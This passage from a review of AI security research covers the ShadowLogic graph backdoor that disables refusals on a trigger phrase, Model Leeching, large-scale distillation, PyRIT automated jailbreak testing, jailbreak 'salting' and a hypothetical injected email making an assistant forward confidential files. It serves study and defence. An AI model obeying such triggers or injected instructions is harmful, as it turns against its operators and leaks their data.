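All these removal methods target what a model has learned. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, instead put a backdoor in the computational graph, without retraining the model. Developers often convert finished models to formats such as ONNX, which store the graph and let the model run on many kinds of hardware. The researchers added operations to the graph that check the input for a secret phrase. If the phrase is there, the added operations shift the model's internal activity away from the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. The researchers also disguised the check to resemble the model's normal operations.

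Before the change, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B complied with none of the harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. With the backdoor active, they complied with 62 and 70 per cent respectively. Response time rose by 1.2 per cent, about 5 milliseconds. Schulz and colleagues found the modified models' ordinary answers visually indistinguishable from the original models' but report no benchmark scores. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive further training, though earlier work on an image model suggests it might.

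Schulz and colleagues recommend computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the whole graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted models, and comparing graphs automatically whenever a company redeploys a model. These checks don't require the trigger or clean training data, but the paper does not test them. They also call traditional checksums ineffective, which is true of checksums that cover only the weights, but a checksum of the entire file would change after any edit.

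Finding a trusted version to compare with is harder. Legitimate conversion and optimisation tools also rewrite graphs, so a company's untampered file may not match any published hash. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, and does not protect the company if the publisher's copy contains the backdoor.

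## Copying and manipulating language models through their interfaces

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights on their own servers. Customers send text, called a prompt, and get text back through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send prompts. Outsiders have only black-box access, so they cannot plant a backdoor in the model file. They can still train a copy on the model's answers, or look for prompts that make the model do what its owner tried to prevent.

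### A $50 copy of one skill

Birch and colleagues, from Lancaster University and the AI security start-up Mindgard, presented Model Leeching at CAMLIS in 2023. They targeted ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and copied its ability to answer questions about a short text. They used SQuAD, a public dataset of about 100,000 questions, each paired with a passage that contains the answer.

The researchers wrote a template that asked ChatGPT for the exact answer, the sentence it came from, or "UNSURE". They used the template for every question and discarded the failures, about one in six, which left 83,335 usable answers. The process took 48 hours and cost $50, or 0.06 cents per usable answer. They estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged 3.6 cents per example, 60 times as much.

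They then trained six small open models on 76,130 of the answers and kept the other 7,205 for testing. The best copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73 per cent of the time. It was about as accurate as ChatGPT, matching SQuAD's own answers 75 per cent of the time, compared with ChatGPT's 74 per cent. Birch and colleagues describe the copies as 100 times smaller than ChatGPT, but the sizes they give (at most 123 million parameters against 175 billion) differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

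The 73 per cent figure makes the copying look more successful than it was. SQuAD includes the correct answers, so anyone can train a small model on it without using ChatGPT. The researchers trained the same six models this way as baselines, and these were about as accurate as the copies. The copies agreed with ChatGPT more often, but by 10.49 per cent at most. Even if that means percentage points rather than a relative increase, the best copy's baseline must have matched ChatGPT on more than 62 per cent of questions, because both were good at the task.

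The extra agreement is therefore the evidence of copying, and it presumably includes some of ChatGPT's characteristic mistakes. An attacker who only wanted a question-answering model would have gained almost nothing. A task without public answers would have been a better test.

*JudgeStealer* (2026) classifies Model Leeching as "functionality extraction", which copies a model's behaviour rather than recovering its weights or architecture. Lancaster University's press release, *AI researchers expose critical vulnerabilities within major LLMs*, was less precise, describing the model's answers as giving away "how the model works".

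### Practising on the copy

Birch and colleagues also used the best copy to prepare an attack on ChatGPT. The attack adds a false sentence to a passage to make the model answer a question about the passage incorrectly. At first it succeeded 28 per cent of the time on the copy and 26 per cent on ChatGPT. The researchers then generated more variations, chose the 7,205 that worked best on the copy, and sent them to ChatGPT.

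They report that this increased success against ChatGPT by 11 per cent, but don't specify whether the increase is relative (from 26 to 29 per cent) or in percentage points (from 26 to 37 per cent). Their chart suggests percentage points. The copy's gain of 26 would then take it to 54 per cent, whereas a relative gain would take it only to about 35 per cent and leave half the chart empty, since the axis runs to 70 per cent.

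The same chart shows a gain of almost 27 against the baseline, a small model that had never seen ChatGPT's answers. This is slightly more than the gain against the copy, so an attacker might have been able to prepare the improved attack without extracting anything from ChatGPT. To find out, the researchers would have had to choose a second set of examples using the baseline and send those to ChatGPT too.

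### Extraction on an industrial scale

In 2026 AI companies reported much larger extraction campaigns. They call the practice distillation, the general term for training one model on another's outputs. Companies also legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the company said in September that Alibaba had run a larger campaign from May to July, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

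| Who collected the answers, by Anthropic's account for the companies | Exchanges | Multiple of Model Leeching |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and colleagues | about 100,000 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | 1,510 |

Birch and colleagues had pointed out that attackers could get around usage limits by spreading their queries over several API keys. Anthropic describes resellers doing this, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with those of ordinary customers. Each prompt can look harmless, so Anthropic searches for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its queries to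 that model within 24 hours.

The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Good training data for these skills is much harder to find than SQuAD, so the copiers probably gained more than Birch and colleagues did. The size of the gain is unclear, because Anthropic reported the number of exchanges but did not compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them. The company also presents the campaigns as a reason for US export controls on chips, which it already supported.

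Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, identifies a distillation case as the only misuse case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less of this text, an equivalent range.

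These figures come from a product in use, so they are more informative about practice than a laboratory test, but a company can only count extraction that it recognises. Copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks.

### Membership inference

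Little research at CAMLIS covers membership inference, which means working out whether a model was trained on a given record. No title in the 2024 list of talks or the 2025 proceedings mentions it. The closest is William Fleshman's 2024 talk, *AdapterSwap*, about removing data from language models and controlling access to it. Birch and colleagues name membership inference as one of the attacks possible with an extracted model, but they did not try it.

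### Automated testing with PyRIT

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Testers check for jailbreaks and for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the model will read, such as an email or web page. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so a tester who tries each attack once will miss some failures and can't estimate how often each attack works.

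PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, lets testers run such attacks in bulk. Microsoft's AI red team developed it from a set of one-off scripts, and Gary Lopez Munoz presented it at CAMLIS in 2024. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components:

- Datasets hold the test prompts.
- Converters change the prompts' wording, language or format.
- Targets are the connections to the models or applications under test.
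- Scorers judge the replies, often by asking another language model whether a reply is harmful.
- Memory stores every exchange.
- Orchestrators combine the other parts into a complete test.

A simple orchestrator sends a batch of prompts and collects the scores. A more complex one uses a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and writes the next message until the attack succeeds or the conversation reaches its limit.

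In a demonstration, the researchers used PyRIT to play Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password from a chatbot at ten levels of difficulty. PyRIT solved the first four, and the researchers report no results for the rest. In one transcript, the automatic scorer mistakenly recorded a success when the chatbot had named the letters in the password but had not given the password itself.

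The more realistic test used Phi-3, a series of models that Microsoft released openly. Over six weeks, the red team tested candidate versions with more than a thousand prompts covering 15 kinds of harm. The team simulated an unskilled attacker and a moderately skilled one, and carried out some of the second attacker's longer conversations by hand. Developers trained the models further to correct the failures and returned them for another round. After several rounds, Phi-3-mini gave far fewer harmful answers in every category.

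Lopez Munoz and colleagues caution that their percentages are inflated, because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful answers. They do not report whether the final tests included attacks that the developers had not trained the model to resist. If they did not, the improvement could be partly specific to the tests, as with the padding defence that David Elkind presented in 2019.

There is good evidence that Microsoft uses PyRIT. Lopez Munoz and colleagues count more than 100 red-teaming operations that used it, including work on the company's Copilot assistants. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool moved the company's red team from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. Evidence from outside the company is weaker. By July 2024 about 1,500 people had starred the project on the code-sharing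 site GitHub, which shows interest but not necessarily use. Automatic reports and a wider range of attack algorithms were still only planned then.

### Salting a model against reused jailbreaks

Many companies build their chatbots on the same few models and change them little, so an attacker can work out a jailbreak on one copy and reuse it on the others. Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* compares this to an old attack on passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form. Attackers used to scramble common passwords in advance and collect the results in tables, which worked on any site that used the same scrambling method. Websites responded by adding a different random value, a "salt", to each password before scrambling it, which made the tables useless.

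Vörös, in *Locking it down*, describes a similar defence for language models, which the Sophos team presented at CAMLIS in 2025. It alters the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal, the same kind of pattern that the ShadowLogic backdoor suppresses. The defender first finds the pattern's direction *r* by comparing the model's average activity on two sets of prompts:

*r* = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

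The defender then trains the model a little more, with an added penalty whenever its activity on a harmful prompt points along *r*:

loss = ordinary training loss + penalty for alignment with *r*

The ordinary loss still rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The penalty pushes it to refuse through a different internal pattern.

In a simplified example, two numbers describe the model's activity, and the original model refuses when the first is high. A harmful request produces (3, 1), so the model refuses. An attacker then finds a jailbreak that lowers the first number by 4, and the model complies. The same request produces (0, 3) in the salted copy, which refuses when the second number is high. The old jailbreak still lowers the first number, but the second stays at 3, so the salted copy refuses. Real models have thousands of such numbers, and a jailbreak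 may affect many of them, so the numbers it changes are rarely this separate from those that trigger refusal in the salted copy.

Vörös tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 300 jailbreaks per model that had all worked before salting. After salting, 2.75 per cent still worked on Llama 2 and 1.35 per cent on Vicuna. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, showed no statistically significant change.

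The harmful prompts for both training and testing came from AdvBench, so the models could have learned to refuse those particular requests. This probably does not explain most of the effect, because in Vörös's comparison, ordinary training on the same data without the penalty left roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the jailbreaks working on Llama 2. Changing the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, gave results in the same range.

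Each password gets a different salt, but Vörös did not report whether a jailbreak prepared on one salted copy of a model fails on another. He tested only jailbreaks prepared on an unsalted model. If many companies salted a model in the same way, their copies might again share a weakness. Someone who obtained a salted copy could also prepare new jailbreaks for it.

Vörös recommends combining salting with other safeguards, such as prompt filters, and leaves larger models and other kinds of jailbreak to future work. Neither Sophos article reports that any product uses salting.

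### From a new attack to a deployed defence

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, start from the assumption that attackers can get past any detector. They cite tests by Hackett and colleagues in which some attacks bypassed prominent filters up to 100 per cent of the time. A security company should therefore aim to respond quickly, as antivirus companies do. Swanda and colleagues work at Cisco, whose system checks the prompts and replies that pass between customers and their language models. Their process has eight steps:

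1. Every night, software collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. Analysts can add other items.
2. The software scores each item and passes those above a threshold to an analyst.
3. A language model drafts a report on the attack. The analyst checks the report against the source, and considers whether existing defences already cover the attack and whether a new one might block harmless prompts.
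4. If the attack has recognisable wording, an analyst writes a rule for YARA, a pattern-matching tool originally made for identifying malware.
5. Analysts add the technique to a program that generates many examples of the attack. The team uses these to train a machine learning detector, which can recognise variations that a fixed rule would miss.
6. Language models, people and existing rules label the data as harmful or harmless. People concentrate on borderline cases and on detections from real customers.
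7. The team tests the new rule or detector on stored prompts and then releases it gradually.
8. Analysts review what it catches and misses, and correct it.

The score in the second step is a weighted sum:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the affected models, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* the ease of carrying out the attack. The score runs from 0 to 5. Suppose a preprint describes a serious attack, with *T* = 5, *M* = 4, *S* = 2 and *E* = 4. It scores about 3.7. The same attack from a source with *S* = 5 would score about 4.7. Swanda and colleagues describe the technique as the main factor, but their formula gives the source's credibility equal weight. A dangerous attack that first appears in an obscure source could therefore wait longer for attention.

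Labels for harmless prompts have to be extremely accurate. A test set with one in 100 harmless prompts mislabeled cannot show whether a product meets a target of wrongly blocking at most one in 1,000.

Cisco's release process also guards against new false alarms. The team installs each new version beside the old one instead of editing the old one. A new detector first runs in "shadow mode", where the team records its verdicts without acting on them. The team then moves customers over gradually and can switch them back if something goes wrong. Changes to detectors take days to weeks, but YARA rules can go out sooner because their effects are easier to predict.

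Swanda and colleagues write that the system runs in production and that its use by businesses "has validated the platform's effectiveness". They give no detection rates, false positive rates or number of attacks stopped to support the second claim. They also do not report how long a typical rule takes to reach customers, although speed is the main reason for the design. Their paper is good evidence of how one company organises this work, but not of how well the defence performs.

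### Testing more than the model

Safety tests can miss weaknesses even in the model itself. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) converted text-only safety tests into ones that combine text with images. They found that four open models refused less often when the models understood the combined version, but they did not test closed models.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more broadly that AI red teams concentrate on finding bad outputs from models and neglect the software, people and organisations around them. For example, a company might use an assistant that reads emails and can send files. A hidden instruction in an email could tell it to forward a confidential document. Because forwarding documents is part of the assistant's job, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may not recognise this one as harmful. The company could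 restrict which files the assistant can send or require an employee's approval, but testing the model alone would not reveal that these controls were missing.

Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. "Micro-level" work tests the model, while "macro-level" work examines the whole system across seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team might ask whether the product needs AI. During development, it would look for compromised software from outside suppliers, and during maintenance, it would check whether frequent false alarms were leading staff to ignore real ones. At retirement, it would check whether sensitive data remained in backups. They also recommend shared channels for reporting flaws, continued monitoring after release, and regular exchange of findings between the two levels.

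The criticism applies more to some of the CAMLIS work than to the rest. Salting changes only the model, and the Phi-3 tests covered only the model. But PyRIT can also test complete applications and place test instructions in a web page that an application might read. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who used PyRIT at Microsoft, recommend choosing attacks according to what a system can do and where people use it. Cisco's gradual releases and checks on labelling address faults in the defence system itself, which is close to what Majumdar and colleagues want.

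Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. A direct test would give two teams the same product and equal time, have one examine only the model and the other the whole system, and compare the faults they found. The full programme is so broad that a team with six weeks before a release could not cover all seven stages thoroughly. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal requires organisational change and tools that nobody has yet built, and that methods from conventional cybersecurity may not transfer to AI systems, whose behaviour is less predictable.
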